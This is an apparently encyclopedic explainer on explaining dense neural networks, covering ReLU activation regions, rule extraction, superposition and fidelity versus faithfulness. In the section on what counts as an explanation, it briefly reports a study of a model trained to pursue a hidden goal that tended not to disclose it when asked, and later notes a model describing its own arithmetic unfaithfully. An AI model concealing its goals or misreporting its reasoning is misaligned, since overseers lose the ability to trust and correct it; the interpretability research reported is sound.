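# Methods for explaining densely connected neural networks

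## What a dense network computes and what explaining it means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first such unit in 1943 as a simplified model of a nerve cell. Networks of units derived from theirs now recognise speech, help to read medical scans and, as large language models, write text. A training procedure, rather than a person writing rules, determines what such a network does by adjusting its internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

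Much of that difficulty comes from how the neurons connect. In a densely connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before it, so a complete account of what one neuron responds to has to include that whole layer. Researchers have proposed several quite different methods for producing accounts that people can read, and they disagree about how well those accounts match the network.

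### Neurons, layers and connections

A neuron performs one short calculation. It multiplies each input x₁, …, xₙ by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the nonlinearity:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = max(0, z)

The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Many language models use smoother curves of a similar shape, but the ReLU is the easiest to analyse because the neuron is either on (it "fires"), when z is above zero, or off. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Without this nonlinearity, a network of any depth would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

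A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. With their weights as the rows of a matrix W, the layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), and the vector h becomes the input of the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a plain stack of them is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Large language models also contain MLPs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two basic components of these models as MLP layers, which process information at each position in the text, and attention layers, which move information between positions.

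A neuron's fan-in is the number of inputs it receives through nonzero weights. If each neuron in a layer of 1,000 is connected to every neuron in a previous layer of 1,000, each has a fan-in of 1,000 and the layer has a million weights. In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so most connections are absent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and in the sparsest of these, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

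The word "sparse" has more than one meaning here. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks, are often called sparse, but Gao and colleagues class them as dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. A neuron inside an expert still reads from everything that reaches that expert. A network can also have sparse activations, with most of its neurons off for any given input, even when every connection is in place.

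### One neuron written out in full

Suppose a neuron in a lending model takes three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady income (x₁), has savings (x₂), and has missed a payment (x₃). Its weights are 2, 1 and −2, and its bias is −0.5, so z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5. There are eight possible input patterns.

| Income x₁ | Savings x₂ | Missed payment x₃ | Total z | Output | Fires? |
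|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **yes** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **yes** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **yes** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **yes** |

The neuron fires when the applicant has both income and savings, or has one of the two and no missed payment. These conditions cover all four firing rows.

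The sentence describes exactly when the neuron fires, but it leaves out how strongly. When the neuron fires, its output ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, and that difference affects the next layer. The sentence also fits other neurons. One with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and the same bias fires in the same four cases but does different arithmetic.

The sentence was easy to write because the table was short and the inputs had names. A fourth input would double the table to sixteen rows. Deeper in a network, the inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which often have no single meaning that a person could name, partly because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

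### From one neuron to a network

Once neurons read from other neurons, whether one of them fires depends on which earlier ones fired. The record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, work through a network small enough to draw, with two numerical inputs, a first hidden layer of two neurons and a second of four. The totals in the first layer are

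z₁ = (−x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Two diagonal lines through the origin therefore divide the plane of possible inputs into four quadrants, one for each combination of on and off. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the total for one neuron in the second layer is z₁ + z₂/4 − 0.3, or about −0.53x₁ + 0.88x₂ − 0.3 in terms of the original inputs. Where only the second is on, the z₁ term disappears and the total becomes about 0.18x₁ + 0.18x₂ − 0.3, even though the weights are the same.

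The second layer cuts the quadrants further, dividing the square of inputs from −1 to 1 into 22 pieces in total. Six neurons have 2⁶ = 64 conceivable combinations of on and off, but many cannot occur. For instance, where only z₁ is positive, the first neuron of the second layer fires when z₁ is above 0.3 and the third fires only when z₁ is above 0.9, so the third is never on while the first is off.

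Inside each piece, the network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = w̃·x + b̃. Sudjianto and colleagues find it by setting the contribution of every off neuron to zero and multiplying the remaining weight matrices together. The formula is exact for every input that shares the activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a piece an activation region and reserve "linear region" for the largest connected area on which the formula stays the same. One linear region can contain many activation regions, for example when a whole layer is off. For typical weights the two counts are nearly equal, and much of the literature uses "linear region" for both.

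### What counts as an explanation

A list of linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, completely describes a ReLU network. Whether the list explains the network depends on what the explanation is for.

The most common purpose of explaining a network is to find errors. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) points out that networks with excellent test scores can still fail in unexpected ways, and that an explanation helps engineers locate the cause but does not by itself make the network more reliable. Auditors also have a legal reason to seek explanations. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) notes that the European Union's data protection regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". AI safety researchers worry that a model's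 answers could look harmless while its internal computation serves some other end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions an experiment on a version of the company's model Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features connected with it.

Researchers disagree about how short an explanation has to be. Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand, and they accept that the Linux source code qualifies even though it is overwhelming. A stricter standard is simulatability, one of the forms of transparency listed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which requires that a person be able to take in the whole model and work through it. Rudin (2018) leans toward the stricter view in *Stop Explaining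 Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, citing the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The lending neuron meets both standards. The list of 22 formulas, for a network with only six hidden neurons, meets the first but probably not the second.

An explanation can be shorter if it covers less of the network's behavior. A global explanation covers everything the network does, and a local explanation covers one prediction. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) illustrates the difference with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of questions. A small tree is its own global explanation. A large one may be too big to grasp, but the path from its root to a single leaf still explains the decision made there, provided the tree is not too deep. The linear formula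 for one region of a ReLU network falls between global and local, since it holds for a whole set of similar inputs but not outside that set.

Explanations also differ in whether they come after training. A post-hoc explanation starts from an already trained network. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, usually by restricting its form before or during training. Rudin argues that people should use only readable models for high-stakes decisions, and that on structured data with meaningful inputs these models are often as accurate as others or nearly so. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, which weights some words of a text more heavily than others. Many researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation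 until later work cast doubt on that use.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation can reproduce all of a network's outputs and still be entirely wrong about how the network computes them, so it is useful to distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's outputs match the network's. If a small decision tree gives the same answer as the network on 95 of 100 cases, its fidelity on those cases is 95%. Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes the computation itself, or in the words of Jacovi and Goldberg, how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Usage varies, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats closeness of outputs as one way of measuring faithfulness.

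Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model that relies on race could imitate the predictions quite well. It would have high fidelity but would mislead a judge about how the original model made its prediction.

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face on which 10 + 3 = 1, allows a more exact example. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two procedures for doing it. Both place the numbers around a circle and give each candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. With w a fixed multiple of 2π/59, the scores are

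Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first procedure adds two angles, and the second averages two points and uses the average's position inside the circle. The extra factor in the second formula does not depend on c and is never zero for a modulus of 59, so both formulas pick the same answer for every pair of numbers. A Clock explanation of a Pizza network would therefore have perfect fidelity but describe the wrong computation. The size of the scores distinguishes the two formulas. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks and found that the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the scores, compared with 99% for the Pizza formula.

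Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks of both types from the earlier project and examined whole groups of neurons together. They found the same disc-shaped arrangement in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and they argue that the Clock procedure, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in training. The two teams agree on the networks' outputs but disagree about the computation that produces them, even though the networks are small enough to test on every possible input.

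Language models complicate this further because they can produce explanations of themselves. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 in a single step, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, in that people find it convincing, but on this evidence it is unfaithful. However, the researchers traced the paths through a more readable replacement model that captures the original only imperfectly, and they treat such traces as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original.

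Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness because anyone who can run the network can count how often the explanation disagrees with it. Tests of faithfulness rely on indirect signs, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these tests as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use than whether it is faithful at all, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something.

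### Five answers

Researchers have tried five main ways of making a dense network readable. One is to translate it into if-then rules or an exact formula. Attribution methods score each input or internal part by its contribution to an output. Surrogate methods fit a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the network's outputs. Decomposition splits the network's activations or weights into pieces, in the hope that each has one recognisable meaning or job. Sparse training produces a new network in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few enough inputs for a person to follow.

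## Why readable descriptions grow with the number of inputs per neuron

The lending neuron could be described in one sentence because it had only three inputs. A neuron in a dense network may have a thousand, and four obstacles then make it hard to describe readably. A complete table of the neuron's behaviour doubles in length with every input. The number of if-then rules needed to summarise the table can grow almost as fast. A layer has far more on-off combinations than neurons. Finally, the neurons may not represent any concept, in which case even a short rule about them explains little. A method can remove one of these obstacles without removing the others.

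### Tables double with each input

A truth table for k binary inputs has 2ᵏ rows. That is 64 rows for 6 inputs, 1,048,576 for 20, and a 302-digit number for 1,000.

This growth limits how many inputs a neuron can have when engineers build it in hardware as a lookup table. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip made largely of small lookup tables that engineers can fill in. Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues (2020), in *LogicNets*, turned trained neurons into such tables by running each neuron on every possible input and recording its output. For a neuron with six one-bit inputs, the table is shorter than the list of constants, taking 64 bits while the six weights and four other constants take 320. By nine inputs the table is longer, and Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, puts it at 2,048 bits for eleven. A neuron with 32 one-bit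 inputs would need close to a hundred million six-input tables, far more than the largest FPGAs of the time contained.

Most neurons take inputs with more than two possible values, which makes the problem worse. A table for F inputs of B bits each requires 2^(BF) entries (*ConvLUT*, 2026). Akhauri gives the example of a neuron with three inputs, like the lending neuron, but with 16 bits for each input and for the output. Its table would take up about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

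Umuroglu and colleagues kept their tables small by training sparse networks with coarse activations, so that no neuron received more than 15 bits of input in total. An earlier system, NullaNet, kept the dense connections and sampled the table instead of filling it in, so it only approximates the network. According to *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* (2026), restricting neurons to few inputs significantly limits what the network can represent.

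No notation can avoid this growth for every function. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) gives the number of possible functions of N binary inputs as 2^(2^N), which is 16 for two inputs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. Telling them all apart takes 2^N bits, one for each row of the truth table, so in any notation some functions need a description as long as the table.

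A single neuron, however, can compute only some of these functions. With two inputs it can compute 14 of the 16, all except "exactly one is on" and "both or neither". With three inputs it can compute 104 of 256, and the share keeps falling as inputs are added. The neuron's weights and bias describe it completely in N + 1 numbers. Its truth table is long because a truth table can express any function, including the many that a single neuron can't compute.

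### The number of rules depends on the language

The weights are compact, but unlike a rule, they do not give explicit conditions for the neuron to fire. A set of facts about the inputs is a sufficient condition if it guarantees that the neuron fires whatever the other inputs are, and it is minimal if dropping any one fact breaks the guarantee. The lending neuron has three minimal sufficient conditions: income and savings, income and no missed payment, and savings and no missed payment. In short, the neuron fires when at least two of the three favourable facts hold.

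If a neuron has k inputs of equal weight and fires when at least half of them are on, every set of k/2 inputs is a minimal sufficient condition. The number of these sets is the binomial coefficient C(k, k/2). The table below compares five exact descriptions of this neuron. The flowchart checks one input at a time and merges branches that have reached the same running count of inputs that are on.

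| Inputs | All rows of the truth table | Rows on which it fires | Minimal sufficient conditions | Questions in the flowchart | Weights and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 42 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 638 | 252 | 30 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 616,666 | 184,756 | 110 | 21 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 614,429,672 | 155,117,520 | 240 | 31 |

With 20 inputs, the list of conditions is less than a third as long as the list of firing rows, but both are too long to read. The list of conditions cannot be shortened. For any ten inputs, there is a row on which exactly those ten are on, and the only sufficient condition that covers this row is the one naming all ten. The list therefore needs all 184,756 conditions.

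The same rule can be written in one line as "at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on." Researchers who extract rules from networks call this an M-of-N rule. The 184,756 conditions are needed only when the description language has "and" and "or" but no way to count. Any claim that a neuron is too complicated to describe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the language used.

Umuroglu and colleagues saw a similar effect in hardware. Their formula predicted that one of their networks, which detects intrusions into computer networks, would need 473,308 small lookup tables. After software simplified the logic, it needed only 3,586. For the smallest of their networks for classifying particle jets from physics experiments, the same process only reduced the number of tables from 330 to 214. Simplification can remove many tables when the function has structure to exploit, but they note that the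 exponential trend remains.

The short "at least M of N" form usually fails because the weights are unequal. Suppose six inputs A to F have weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 5. A and B reach 5 with only two inputs on, while B, D and E reach only 4 with three on, so no statement of the form "at least M of the six" fits both cases. The neuron has ten minimal sufficient conditions, half as many as its equal-weight counterpart, but they take several forms: A with B or C; A with any two of D, E and F; B and C with any one of D, E and F; and either B or C with all of D, E and F. The lending neuron avoids this problem only because its weights of 2, 1 and −2 happen to give the same decisions as equal ones.

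A points system still works for the six inputs. A is worth three points, B and C are worth two each, the others are worth one each, and the neuron fires at five or more. A scorecard this simple is readable. For a neuron with 1,000 weights such as 0.37 and −1.12, a scorecard is just as exact, but a reader would have to do the arithmetic case by case to find out which combinations matter. A description that spells out those combinations could double in length with each added input, whereas the scorecard grows by only one number.

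### A layer has many patterns

Even if every neuron had a readable rule, the linear formula that the network applies would still depend on all the neurons in a layer at once. In the six-neuron network described earlier, each first-layer neuron switched between on and off along a line through the plane of inputs. With three inputs that boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. The number of possible activation patterns in a first layer of n neurons is therefore the number of pieces into which n boundaries cut the input space, as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) pointed out.

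Three lines in a plane show why the count can fall short of 2ⁿ. One line makes two pieces and a second makes four. A third line crosses the other two at two points at most, which divide it into three segments. Each segment splits one existing piece in two, so the total is at most seven rather than eight, and one of the eight conceivable patterns never occurs. In general, n ReLU neurons reading d inputs have at most

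C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this count to a 1975 theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky. A layer reaches the maximum when its boundaries have no special alignment, such as two parallel lines or three through one point. Once d is as large as n, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern is possible.

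For 16 neurons, the number of inputs makes a large difference. For comparison, the last column of this table shows a very sparse layer in which each neuron has only one input and the 16 neurons are divided equally among the inputs.

| Inputs to the layer | Most patterns, dense layer | Most patterns, one input per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,517 | 625 |
| 8 | 39,203 | 6,561 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

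In the bottom row, removing 15 of every 16 connections does not lower the maximum. The sparse layer is still easy to describe, because 16 thresholds, one for each input, account for all its patterns. A large number of patterns makes it hard to list them and their formulas, but a short description of another kind may still exist.

Further layers cut the pieces again. For example, a 4-16-16-1 network has 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. Its first hidden layer makes at most 2,517 pieces. Inside each piece, the second layer's totals are linear in the original four inputs, so that layer can cut the piece into at most 2,517 more. The network therefore has at most 2,517², or about 6.3 million, linear regions. Montúfar and colleagues give a much higher general ceiling of 2ᴺ for N hidden neurons, which is about 4.3 billion here.

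Montúfar and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the maximum. With suitable weights, a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons, each at least as wide as the input, can have at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the 4-16-16-1 network this is 4⁴ × 2,517 = 644,352. Putting all 32 hidden neurons in a single layer would give at most 41,449.

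Their proof works by folding. Four ReLU neurons that read the same input x can together produce the zigzag

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3),

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and then does the same again as x goes from 0 to 4. The next layer receives g(x) and cannot tell which of the four stretches x came from, so any cut it makes appears four times in the original input. Folding all four inputs in this way uses up the 16 neurons of the first layer and produces 4⁴ = 256 copies of every piece that the second layer makes.

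A list of the resulting linear formulas would have 644,352 entries, although "fold each input four times, then cut with 16 boundaries" conveys most of the design. Montúfar and colleagues remark that such functions look complicated but have a rigidity that comes from the repetition. They also show that small changes to the weights cannot destroy the regions. This does not establish how often training produces a network like this one, and Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer patterns in practice. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists about a dozen later papers that derive upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of regions.

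### A large search space does not prove a search infeasible

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that engineers can't explain a dense network by reading its parts separately either, because finding meaningful parts is intractable, even if they exist. A candidate part is any subset of the network's connections. Their example, the same 4-16-16-1 network, has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections and therefore 2³³⁶ subsets, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Because every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the wiring doesn't show where one part ends and another begins.

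The number of edge subsets is correct, but it does not show that the search for meaningful parts is hard. A list of 71 names can be arranged in about 8.5 × 10¹⁰¹ orders, which is more than the number of edge subsets, yet a computer can find the alphabetical one with fewer than 400 comparisons. It can do this because each comparison rules out a huge number of orders at once. Showing that the search for meaningful parts is hard would require a proof that no such shortcut exists, which Merry and colleagues do not offer. They acknowledge that they use the word "tractable" loosely.

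The number of edge subsets also doesn't distinguish dense networks from readable models. A sparse network with 336 connections has just as many, and so does a weighted sum of 336 inputs. The argument therefore depends on the claim about boundaries. In a sparse network, a neuron that connects to only 3 of the 16 neurons in the next layer marks out a possible part. The pattern of connections in a dense network gives no such hint, although the weights and activations might. A search could start with the largest weights or with neurons that tend to fire together. Counting subsets can't show whether such hints lead to the right parts, so this has to be tested.

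### Neurons may not stand for concepts

A short rule such as "this neuron fires when neurons 4 and 9 are both on" explains something only if the reader knows what neurons 4 and 9 detect. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. Others had suggested the idea before, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in small trained networks and gave it its standard mathematical form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

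The simplest interesting case has three features and two hidden neurons. In this toy model the hidden neurons pass on their totals without a ReLU, so they can take negative values. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the hidden activations are h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃. To read a feature back out, the model takes the dot product of h and that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU.

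| Active features | Hidden activations | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0.87) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two false readings and the answer is exact. When two are active, they interfere and each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel completely, giving the same result as if none were present. Neither hidden neuron stands for a concept. For example, the first is at 1/2 both when features 1 and 2 are fully on and when feature 1 is on alone at half strength. A full list of rules about the two neurons would be very short but unreadable to anyone who did not know the three directions.

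This arrangement works best if features are rarely active. If each of the three is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active in about 13.5% of inputs and two or more in only 0.7%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. The risk of mistaking one active feature for another grows in proportion to how often features occur. Interference between features that are active together grows with the square of that frequency, so it nearly vanishes when features are rare and unrelated.

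Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a model with two hidden dimensions, which they trained to reproduce five input features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

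In the pentagon, unlike the triangle, neighbouring directions overlap positively. They are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind, because a ReLU does not remove it. The toy models learned a slightly negative bias, which removes small false readings.

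Larger networks have much more room for superposition, because the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n, while only n directions can be at exact right angles. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network with two features, x and y, and two neurons could compute x + y in one neuron and x − y in the other. Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there would be no more features than neurons and a simple change of coordinates would separate the features.

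The toy model stores features and recovers them, but a network also has to compute with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the task of detecting every pair of features that are active together. One neuron can detect one pair, since max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are on. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In their design, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons that read both x₁ and x₂ then detects that pair with little error, provided few features are active at a time. For m features, the number of neurons needed grows only as about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition.

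Each neuron in this design follows a short M-of-N rule, "at least 2 of these N features". But the rule covers many unrelated pairs, and a particular active pair can be detected only from the average over many neurons. Hänni and colleagues also proved that such pairs can be read out from sufficiently wide layers even when the weights are random. This makes it more plausible that trained networks use something similar, but does not show that they do.

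*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that there is a limit to how many features a layer can compute this way. Suppose a network must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ pairs, and its weights determine which list. Specifying the list takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The design by Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this limit because it computes all pairs at once and leaves the choice among them to the readout. For 1,000 neurons, n²/log n is about 100,000, up to a constant factor that the theory leaves open. That is far below the exponential number of features that the same neurons could store, but explaining a layer at this limit would still require finding about a hundred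 features per neuron.

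## Translating the network into rules and exact formulas

The oldest way to explain a trained network is to rewrite it as statements of logic or algebra, such as "if an applicant has income and savings, the neuron fires." Anyone who can run the network can test this statement, and a single applicant with income and savings for whom the neuron stays off would refute it. An importance score of 0.4 for income is harder to refute because it does not by itself predict any output.

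Testing can refute a rule but rarely confirm it. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) object that explanations built from samples leave the network's behaviour on other inputs unknown. A mathematically proved rule holds for every input that meets its conditions, which is the strongest argument for explaining networks in logic. An auditor could also check the proof without trusting whoever produced it.

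A proof about a network's outputs doesn't show how the network computes them. The Clock and Pizza procedures give the same answer to every sum, so any true rule about those answers holds for both. Rules about individual neurons describe the computation more closely, and much of the early work started with them.

### One neuron at a time

Take a neuron with four on-off inputs, A, B, C and D. Their weights are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 5. An algorithm called SUBSET looks for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee firing. No single input reaches 5. Two pairs do, A with B and A with C. The only set of three that contains neither pair is B, C and D, which also reaches 5. The search therefore ends with three rules:

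- If A and B are on, the neuron fires.
- If A and C are on, the neuron fires.
- If B, C and D are on, the neuron fires.

These rules are exact because they cover the seven input patterns, out of 16, on which the neuron fires, and no others. But the number of sets to search doubles with each added input, and the list of rules can be very long, as with the 184,756 conditions for a neuron with 20 equal weights.

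*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) used M-of-N rules to shorten the lists. The method groups inputs with similar weights, gives every input in a group the average weight, and drops groups that don't affect the result. It also readjusts the neuron's threshold, because averaging shifts the totals.

The four-input neuron shows why the threshold matters. Averaging all four weights gives 2 apiece, so three inputs must be on to reach the threshold of 5. The resulting rule, "3 of 4," is wrong on two of the 16 patterns, A with B alone and A with C alone. Grouping only A, B and C gives them an average weight of 2⅓, but the same two patterns are still wrong if the threshold stays at 5. Lowering it to 4.5 makes D irrelevant and produces the rule "at least two of A, B and C," which is shorter than the first rule and wrong on only one pattern, B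 with C alone.

Towell and Shavlik reported that their rules closely matched the accuracy of the networks they came from and were "human comprehensible." However, they had built expert knowledge into each network and trained it to refine that knowledge before extracting rules. Many neurons therefore stood for named concepts from the start, an advantage that networks trained from random weights lack. The conference version, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, used problems from molecular biology, where experts already had rules.

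Another approach is to remove connections before looking for rules. NeuroRule, which Hongjun Lu, Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu developed in the 1990s, trains a network with a penalty on its weights, then deletes weak connections and retrains as long as accuracy stays acceptable. It sorts the activations of each remaining hidden neuron into a few clusters and writes rules for the combinations of clusters. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a related method, FERNN, which keeps the weights of insignificant connections small during training so that pruning can remove them.

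Pruning changes the network that the rules explain. Deleting D from the four-input neuron halves its truth table and leaves only two rules, but the neuron no longer fires when B, C and D are on without A. The two rules are exact for the pruned neuron but wrong about the original on that one input pattern. This doesn't matter if the pruned network replaces the original, but if the original stays in use, someone has to check how far the two differ.

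### Rules for deeper networks

A rule for a neuron in a late layer is written in terms of neurons in the layer before it. To get a rule in terms of the network's inputs, a method has to replace each of those neurons with its own rules, and repeat this layer by layer back to the first.

CRED, an algorithm by Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto, extracts rules from networks with one hidden layer. According to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), it first grows a decision tree that predicts the output from the hidden activations. It then grows trees that predict those activations from the inputs, and turns the branches into if-then rules. DeepRED, published by Jan Ruben Zilke and colleagues in 2016, repeats this tree-growing process for every hidden layer. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that DeepRED also prunes unnecessary inputs and uses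 C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm that favours small trees.

Substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in four ways, each requiring three conditions of its own. Substituting once turns the rule into 4³ = 64 rules with nine conditions each. Substituting again gives each of those nine conditions four alternatives, producing 64 × 4⁹, or about 16.8 million, rules with 27 conditions each. Many would be redundant or contradictory, but unless a program simplifies along the way, it has to generate them before it can discard them.

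*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) finds that DeepRED's running time grows exponentially for this reason. A successor, REM-D, substitutes earlier and does better in practice, but its running time also grows exponentially. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes DeepRED as unsuitable for image tasks and other tasks with many inputs.

DeepRED's rules are also less exact than SUBSET's. It fits its trees to the activations from a set of example inputs, not directly to the weights, so a tree can be wrong about an input unlike those examples. An error in one layer's rules passes into every rule built on them. One way to avoid both problems is to skip the substitution and explain each layer separately, in terms of the layer before it. That doesn't produce a complete explanation, but it shows how well rules can describe a layer.

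### How accurate rules are in each layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured this for networks that classify images in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. Each neuron in the first layers of a convolutional network receives input from only a small patch of the image, but the last layers are usually dense.

For each neuron, the method picks a threshold that turns its activation into on or off, choosing the one that tells most about the network's final answer. It picks thresholds for the neuron's inputs in a similar way and reverses any input with a negative weight. Then it sorts the inputs by the size of their weights. It tries every M-of-N rule on the largest input, on the two largest, on the three largest and so on, and scores each rule R by

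L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R).

E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. C measures the rule's complexity. It is the logarithm of the rule's length when written with only "and" and "or," divided by the largest value possible for that number of inputs. β sets how heavily the score penalises complexity.

For the neuron with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, "at least two of A, B and C" has an error of 1/16 and a complexity of about 0.72, while "A is on" has an error of 3/16 and a complexity of 0. The search picks the longer rule until β passes about 0.17, then switches to the shorter one. Sorting by weight is guaranteed to find the best M-of-N rule when inputs can take all combinations of values, but not when they are correlated, as they usually are in a trained network.

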